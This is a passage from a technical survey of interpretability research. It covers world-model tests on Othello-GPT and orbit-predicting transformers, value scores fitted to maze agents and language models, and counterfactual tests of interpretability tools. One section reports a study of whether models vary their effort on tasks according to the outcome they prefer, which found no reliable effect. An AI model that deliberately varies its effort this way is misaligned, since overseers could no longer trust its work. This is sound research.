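| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0: automatic pass | 0.26–0.30: all fail |
| Effects of altering a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996: automatic pass | 0.52–0.69: all fail |
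| Effects of removing a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997: automatic pass | Same measurement as above |

McCann reports the first result as a near miss and does not adjust the pass mark. McCann also acknowledges the automatic passes. These occurred because the "explanation" was the trained network itself with its parts labelled, so its weights had to match.

McCann kept the pass marks fixed but changed the measurements. He originally planned to compare the network with a separately written program, and to use a quick approximation to predict the effects of altering components. The approximation did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. Its replacement is mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effects, apart from rounding. Setting a pass mark in advance therefore offers little protection unless the researcher also fixes the explanation and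 the method of measurement.

After the failures on the other networks, McCann proposed that networks trained from different seeds have much the same internal states, but in rotated coordinates. On nine versions of Pythia-70m, a sparse autoencoder trained on one version usually reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. With a fitted rotation, the autoencoder recovered 85–99% of the variance. The claim about weights still failed by a factor of more than 250, even after the best alignment McCann could find.

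## World models in networks trained on board games and planetary orbits

A network that predicts the next move in a board game receives only a list of earlier moves, but which moves are legal depends on the state of the board. If the network keeps track of the board internally, researchers say that it has a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this phrase through conditions that experiments can check.

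### Conditions for a world model

Let *x* be the network's input, *z* its activations at some layer and *y* its output. The first part of the network computes *z* = *f*₁(*x*), and the rest computes *y* = *f*₂(*z*). The input comes from observing a world *w*, so *x* = *α*(*w*). The activations contain a world model if some function *g* reads a simplified state of the world, *s*(*w*), from them:

*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *s*(*w*).

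For a board game, *w* is the game in progress, *x* is the list of moves, *s*(*w*) is the board and *g* is a probe. Both *g* and *s* must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without this limit, we could apply any function to the activations and call the result a world model. Further conditions exclude other trivial cases:

| Condition | Formal statement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
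| Learned | No simple function *h* of the input satisfies *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)) | The input already displays the state |
| Emergent | No simple function *h* of the output satisfies *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*) | The task asks for the state, as when a sentiment classifier represents sentiment |
| Causal | Some function *k* of the state gives a varying aspect *a* of the output: *k*(*g*(*z*)) = *a*(*f*₂(*z*)) | The later layers ignore the state |
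| Causally complete | Some function *k* of the state gives the whole output: *k*(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*) | The later layers also use something else |

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear models of geography and social relations. The "emergent" condition excludes the belief geometry of the Mess3 process, because a linear formula recovers the beliefs from the next-token prediction.

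The causal equations need testing on activations that no input produces. Suppose a network stores the board twice and its later layers read only the second copy. The first copy would still predict the output perfectly on ordinary games. Only changing that copy alone, which no input does, would show that it has no effect on the output.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow "local" world models, which hold for only some states of the world, and they expect nothing stronger from general-purpose systems. A network has to represent the current state, but it doesn't have to simulate the results of actions. They don't accept perfect predictions as proof of a world model, since a look-up table could predict every position in noughts and crosses.

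### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. They also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so its accuracy can't have come from memorising games.

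They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% or more for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, but no lower than 25.4% on the random one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they predict whose disc is on a square instead of the disc's colour. With the labels "mine" (the player about to move), "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's, so colour is an XOR of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from the two separately. About half the squares are empty on average over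 a game, so a probe that detects empty squares and guesses the colour of the rest should score about 75%. The best linear colour probe in their tests scored 75.0%.

Their random-network baseline is less useful because it scored at most 37%, well below the 61.8% achieved by guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. The random network in the 2022 study is a better comparison, although that study's probes predict colours.

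To test whether the network uses the board state, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top *N* predictions with the *N* legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors (wrongly included or missing moves), compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations (0.10 errors, compared with 2.72).

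Othello-GPT therefore meets most of the conditions, with some qualifications. Its representation of which squares are occupied is not learned in the sense above, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four that start full. Disc ownership is much harder to work out from the list, and the random network's poor scores suggest that training produced the representation of it. The board representation also appears to be emergent, because many boards have the same legal moves, and a network could predict random legal moves perfectly without distinguishing between those boards. The interventions show that the representation is causal, even on boards outside the training data.

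The board representation does not fully account for the network's move predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Intervening on the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcuts.

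Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, which links a model's features to the board without labelled examples, and they found similar board features across the models. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. The similarity makes it less likely that the result is specific to one network, but it could also arise if the models learned similar shortcuts.

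### Many local rules

An interim report on LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), argues that the network computes the board state using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer.

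The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. There are 1,036 local patterns of discs that make some move legal. Single neurons in three of the later layers, each tied to one move, detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, usually as part of a small group. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, so each contributes little. Switching off such neurons in the last layer raised that probability by 15%, which suggests that they suppress moves that would otherwise be too probable.

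The researchers' best guess is that the network has only these rules, but they can't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm. One reader replied that the distinction may be unclear in a parallel system, because a short program that checks every square in a loop would look like many unrelated local checks if they all ran at once. Another pointed out that a transformer can't feed its finished board for one turn into the same computation for the next, so it has to work from partly computed boards.

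These local rules are consistent with the world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, because their definition requires only that the activations encode the board state, however the network computes it. But the rules undermine the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a form that works in every position. Researchers could test that claim on rare positions where the known local rules should fail together.

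### Sequences that should be treated alike

Another kind of test starts from the states of the world and ignores the activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, a perfect network has to meet two requirements:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, it accepts the same continuations after both.
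- Distinction: if they lead to different states, it accepts the continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other.

The continuations have to be long enough to distinguish different states. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and the game ends only when every column is full. A program that picks columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one and not on the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some continuation separates any two different states, provided the description of the world has no redundant states.

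Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. A continuation counts as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

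| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores for the shortest-route networks are only weak evidence that they lack a map. A network with a perfect map that produced only efficient routes would reject many legal turns and score badly. It should still score well on compression, because the best route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

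The compression test is strict, however. For each pair of sequences, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one sequence, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them after the other. If a continuation averages 50 turns, a network that wrongly rejects one turn in 2,000 at random would fail about half the pairs. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from a network with a nearly perfect map.

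Two further experiments make that reading less likely. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, adding false streets only when a route required them. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and across other streets. When they added random errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's.

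Another test forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes went from producing 99% valid routes to 69%, and with a 10% chance it produced only 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were detours. Its training data included many more unusual positions, which may explain its advantage.

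The same tests support the claims about Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues also studied, scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on finding true differences. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The nonlinear probes had partly detected this contrast, with a lowest error of 9.4% for the championship version and 1.7% for the random-game version, although Vafa and colleagues say that existing tests missed it. The championship version also learned a different task, which was to predict the moves of experts, who avoid bad legal moves. For that task, the order of moves might contain information about the players that is missing from the board position.

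### Extrapolating from small new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network does when it learns something new. Any learner has to extrapolate from limited data, and its inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. If a network has learned to think of games as boards, they reasoned, it should extrapolate in terms of boards. Their inductive-bias probe works as follows when the states are finite:

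1. Give every state a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.
5. Measure how often sequences in the same state get the same answer, and how often those in different states get different answers.

Unlabelled states have no correct answer, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table gives the results for transformers on Othello and on a simple walk along a line of five positions. "From scratch" means that fine-tuning began from random weights.

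| Transformer | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, from scratch | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Walk, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, from scratch | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at separating different boards and no better at treating identical boards alike. The network was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves. Its original task had rewarded it for distinguishing boards by their legal moves.

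A small example shows how a network can pass an ordinary probe and fail this one. Suppose its activations have two coordinates. The first gives the state, and the second records something irrelevant, such as the order of the moves, on a larger scale:

| Sequence | State | Activations | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | (1, 5) | 1 |
| Q | 1 | (1, −5) | −0.92 |
| R | 2 | (−1, 5) | 0.92 |

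A linear probe that reads the first coordinate identifies the state perfectly. Fine-tuning a linear output from zero on the single example "P has label 1" gives the weights (1, 5)/26, because gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to P's activations. The network then outputs nearly opposite values for P and Q, although they share a state, and nearly the same value for P and R. The probe uses the right coordinate because it had enough training labels to identify it, and one fine-tuning example is too few.

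The two tests therefore support different claims. A successful probe, together with an intervention, justifies saying that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. Success on the inductive-bias probe would justify expecting the network to learn new tasks in terms of the board. Failing that probe removes the reason to expect this, but doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board.

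Whether a world model should help a network learn a new task depends on the task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to say which player had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. Coin-toss labels are assigned to whole boards, so changing one disc can reverse the answer. There is no particular reason to expect a network that stores the squares separately to learn such labels easily. The Othello probe also used only the first ten moves of a game, so it doesn't cover the late positions where shortcuts are most common.

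### Orbits and the law of gravity

The paper's best-known experiment compares a transformer with Kepler and Newton. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force that could also be used to answer other questions. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999).

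Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data, and its predictions were poor.

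To find out what law the network had applied, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. For five samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all, and none included both masses and the distance. When the researchers applied the same search to an "oracle", a simple predictor that received the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

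Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their evidence shows that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it does not show that the network switched between laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so a single function produced all the predictions. When no short formula fits a function well, a search for one can easily return a different bad formula for each sample.

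The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't infer it from the positions, but the oracle was given it. The researchers partly compensated by revealing the force at two points on each test orbit. Two other results avoid the problem better. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the orbits, and recovered the force law *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*. There is therefore good evidence that these networks, when fine-tuned this way, don't extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

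A network can predict elliptical orbits without calculating forces, so one that doesn't calculate them may still have learned a different model of the orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the context length, which is how much of the past a transformer can use, controls which world model it learns. This is plausible because a long series of positions is enough to fit an ellipse, while a network given only the last few has to work from the current position and velocity.

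The same paper attributes part of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that the network did not fully learn this spatial map. It identifies smoothness in space as one of three biases that a network needs. Another is stability, because small errors accumulate when a network predicts continuous positions one after another. On this account, the original result reflects one way of encoding orbits as much as it reflects transformers in general.

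Fine-tuning could also distort the structure it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". Vafa and colleagues' checks on Othello give it mixed support. As fine-tuning increased from 10 steps to 500, the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike fell only from 0.775 to 0.714, but the score for an older type of network, the RNN, fell from 0.759 to 0.550. These results are inconclusive because even 10 steps might do some damage.

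Researchers have also begun to use both internal and external tests on the same networks. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned to write plans. It uses linear probes to look for representations of the state of the world and of whether an action is valid, then checks whether the probabilities the models assign to actions distinguish valid actions from invalid ones. The models were fine-tuned only on valid plans, so the invalid actions test them on cases absent from the fine-tuning data.

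## Values attributed to trained agents and language models

Researchers can check a probe for the board in Othello against the true board, but they have no such record of what a network values. They usually infer its values from its choices, so a summary of those choices can be mistaken for an explanation of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) summarised the choices of trained agents as scores and also predicted those scores from the agents' training.

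### Scores for objects in a maze

Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million weights, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each agent received an image of an 8-by-8 maze and moved one cell at a time. It gained 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for each move that did not reach it. The goal was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence. Some mazes also held a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

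Each test maze contained two objects from a set of 24. The set included green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, which no agent had trained to pursue. For each of the 276 possible pairs, Brown and Young ran an agent through 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 moves. The training rewards did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects.

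Their model of these choices gives every object one score *s*, much as chess ratings do for players:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Under this formula, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If an agent chooses A over B with probability 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. If it chooses B over C with probability 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. The odds of A over C must then be 4 × 7/3, or 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90. If the agent instead chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would still rank the three objects consistently, but its choices would not fit the formula.

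Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct, compared with about 50% expected if an agent's preference in each pair were arbitrary. Of the 2²⁷⁶ ways to pick a favourite from every pair of 24 objects, only about 2⁷⁹ match a ranking, so the agents' choices were far more consistent with a ranking than they had to be.

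By itself, though, this result only summarises behaviour, using 24 numbers in place of 276 sets of choice rates. Each object in a held-out pair had already appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting. We can't infer from the scores what a differently trained agent would prefer, or what the same agent would prefer after more training. The scores are also weak evidence about the cause of the choices, because an agent that represents crosses as a goal could have the same scores as one whose visual layers simply respond most strongly to crosses.

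### Predicting the scores from the training sequence

By these scores, agents generalised by shape more than by colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, while the feature new to the second goal gained little. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

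To explain these patterns, Brown and Young devised latent policy gradients, which simulate training on a very small model in place of the real network. The small model has ten latent variables, *w*, as many as there are colours and shapes. If *φ* is a list of ones and zeros recording an object's features, the object's value is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*,

where the matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. With only the goal in the maze, the chance of reaching it is *p* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). Simulated training adjusts *w* to increase

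*J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when *p* is ½, so it stops *p* from rising all the way to 1. Differentiating gives the update for each step:

*w* ← *w* + (1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀ*φ*.

The updates shrink to zero as *v* approaches 1/*τ*. With the fitted *τ* of 0.698, this limit is 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. A second stage of training starts from the *w* that the first stage produced. If there is a distractor, its value is included in the denominator of *p*, so training also changes the value of the distractor's features.

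In a simplified case that we can work through by hand, every feature learns at the same rate without affecting the others, all values start at 0, and *τ* is 1, so training stops when the values of the goal's features add up to 1. Each update divides the shortfall equally between the goal's two features.

| Feature | Red diamond only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
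| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the shortfall is 0.5, and the cross gets half of that, 0.25. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. Reversing the stages would leave the cross at 0.5 and the diamond at 0.25. The same pattern occurs in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light added later. If the two goals shared no features, their order would make no difference in this simplified case, and Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order in agents trained on such goals.

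The model was built to account for these patterns, so reproducing them is weak evidence for it. Predictions for agents left out of the fitting are better evidence. The model has 57 adjustable numbers (the 55 entries of *S*, *τ* and a starting value for *w*), shared by all the agents. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of some agents, then predicted the choices of other agents using only those other agents' training sequences. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed outcomes, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

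| Model | Held-out training sequences | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds interactions between features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No feature affects another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
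| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The first column is a fairly easy test, because a held-out sequence usually shares a goal with several of the sequences used to fit the model. The other two columns are harder tests, and their results are more impressive. A model fitted only to single-goal agents had no examples of how a second goal changes the effects of the first, but it still predicted two-stage agents about twice as well as assigning equal probabilities did.

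Brown and Young also fitted separate scores directly to each agent's choices to see how much lower the mismatch could go. This fit used 7,152 numbers and had a mismatch of 0.092. Their 57-number model, fitted to all the agents, had a mismatch of 0.151, achieving about 79% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities.

However, that baseline is easy to beat. The comparison omits a more demanding one, which would predict the same average preferences for every agent. The model that uses only the last stage is a stronger baseline, and it did clearly worse, so earlier training matters. The evidence that the order of training matters is much weaker. On held-out sequences, ignoring the order made the predictions worse by only 0.002, less than the standard error. Brown and Young acknowledge that order accounts for little of the variation and that their model may not capture it properly. They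 also trained each agent from a single random seed, and used one type of network and one kind of task. The preference for shapes over colours is a known bias of that type of network, so the fitted *S* shouldn't carry over to other types.

### Four assumptions about how values develop

The maze experiment is the first test of a broader research agenda, developmental cognitive interpretability. It aims to predict behaviour in new situations from goals, beliefs and other mental constructs, and to predict these in turn from training. It shares Saphra's interest in training history, but asks for numerical predictions about training sequences that nobody has tried. The agenda depends on four assumptions:

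| Assumption | Evidence from the maze | Position for language models, according to the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure | Consistent choices between new objects | Holds in many areas, but some behaviour depends heavily on context or on accidental correlations in training |
| A few interpretable variables capture the structure | One score per object | Demonstrated, partly by models of pairwise choice |
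| Information about training is enough to predict those variables | Latent policy gradients | Not directly demonstrated |
| What researchers learn from some systems carries over to new training sequences and situations | Tests on unseen types of training | Not directly demonstrated |

The agenda's evidence from language models supports the last two only indirectly. For example, researchers can predict a model's average error on text from the scale of its training, but this falls far short of predicting which outcomes the model will favour. The agenda's proponents say they are most uncertain about whether the approach will scale to language models at all. They plan to start with simple training meant to give a model a particular character.

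### Utilities fitted to a language model's answers

Even the second assumption is disputed for language models. Much of the case for it comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and averaged the results.

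They then gave each outcome *x* a utility that varies randomly around a mean *μ*ₓ with variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model is looser than the one for the maze. If all the variances are equal, probabilities of 0.8 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C imply about 0.91 for A over C. But if the variances can differ, the third probability could be almost anything between 0.7 and 1. The data can still contradict the model, for example by forming a cycle in which the language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

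Such cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. As models grew, the fitted utilities predicted held-out comparisons more accurately, and linear probes could read the utilities from the models' activations more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Among the disturbing values they inferred was that GPT-4o, by their calculation, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

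The high accuracy on held-out pairs has been replicated. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. But as in the maze, the held-out pairs were new combinations of items already used to fit the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' utilities become more alike with scale because the models learn from overlapping text, but they did not use this hypothesis about training to predict any model's utilities in advance.

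The probes add less evidence than they seem to. Good and bad outcomes differ in many ways that a language model would represent anyway, including how pleasant they sound and how most people would judge them. A probe could predict the utilities from any of these differences, whether or not that difference affects the model's choices.

### Whether the answers depend on the question

A common objection is that a model's answers shift with the wording and format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions, changing their punctuation and phrasing, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly. However, a high correlation is easy to get when the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and it doesn't guarantee that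 choices between similarly valued outcomes are stable. The randomly generated rankings they used for comparison are also a very weak null model.

GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" both before and after the options were swapped, so its choice depended on their order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but consistently chose the money when it was $10,000 and the car when the money was $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. This is weaker evidence than the example, because averaging would also remove a habit of favouring one letter that had nothing to do with indifference.

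Surveys of language models' cultural values raise a similar problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether a model's apparent agreement with a culture comes from the model or from the design of the evaluation, and whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. They report significant limitations in current surveys and call for systematic robustness checks.

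*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that earlier models' answers depended somewhat on the order of the options and the exact phrasing. Newer models appear to be more stable, and the paper conjectures that this is because they calculate the expected value whenever the format makes this easy. If so, their stability may reflect arithmetic more than values, since a model that multiplies the probabilities and amounts in a prompt will give the same answer to every paraphrase, whatever it values. Answers still shifted by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale in three purpose-built cases where the prompt did not settle whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint, which left the model to make that value judgement itself.

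### Making an outcome better or worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, replied to *Utility Engineering* with a harder test of whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the original list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and another language model, they kept 100 seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times with the options in both orders.

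On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell as the outcome improved. The figures ranged from 10.1% for a model that had only its initial training on text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the ladders.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The table shows the share of curves that never fell for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

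| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The measure is so strict that changing one answer in 20 can make a curve fall slightly and fail. But it also passes flat curves, so a model that rejects an outcome every time, however much the outcome improves, gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and only 58.0% of them showed a statistically reliable trend with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a reliable trend in 86.1% of its curves but the second-lowest score for never falling. The consistency ranking may therefore partly reflect how little models respond to changes in the outcomes.

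A second analysis by Ajayi and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used an outcome's step on the ladder to help predict the rest. The fitted model ranked a randomly chosen acceptance above a randomly chosen rejection 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. So the tested models tend to prefer better versions of an outcome, including in comparisons outside the fit, but they do not reliably rank versions that differ only slightly.

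Ajayi and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is concentrated in contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom, which would suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The data are too limited to support this claim, since only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities influence how models perform tasks other than answering questions about preferences. They asked the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in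 the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without knowing which version had produced each.

The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
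| Explicit appeal for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The other three changes show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference. The harmful outcomes matter most for interpreting the null result because they show that the promised consequence can affect quality. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with the outcomes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the decline may come from that training rather than from a general tendency to work harder for preferred outcomes.

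The utilities could still affect behaviour despite this result. A person might also prefer one charity to another and write an equally good essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fitted utilities may therefore predict answers to questions that resemble the original choices, such as which charity to support, without predicting how hard a model will work.

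## Whether interpretability tools help predict what a model will do

When a language model does something odd, researchers may use interpretability tools to explain it, but they rarely know the true cause, so they can't check the explanation directly. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a substitute test, counterfactual simulatability, which rates an explanation as good if it helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed version of the input. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three tools that read activations. In its tests, the observer was a language model, and it predicted no better with access to a tool than when it read only the conversation.

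### Finding odd behaviour and its causes

Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
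3. **Investigate.** The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit the model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

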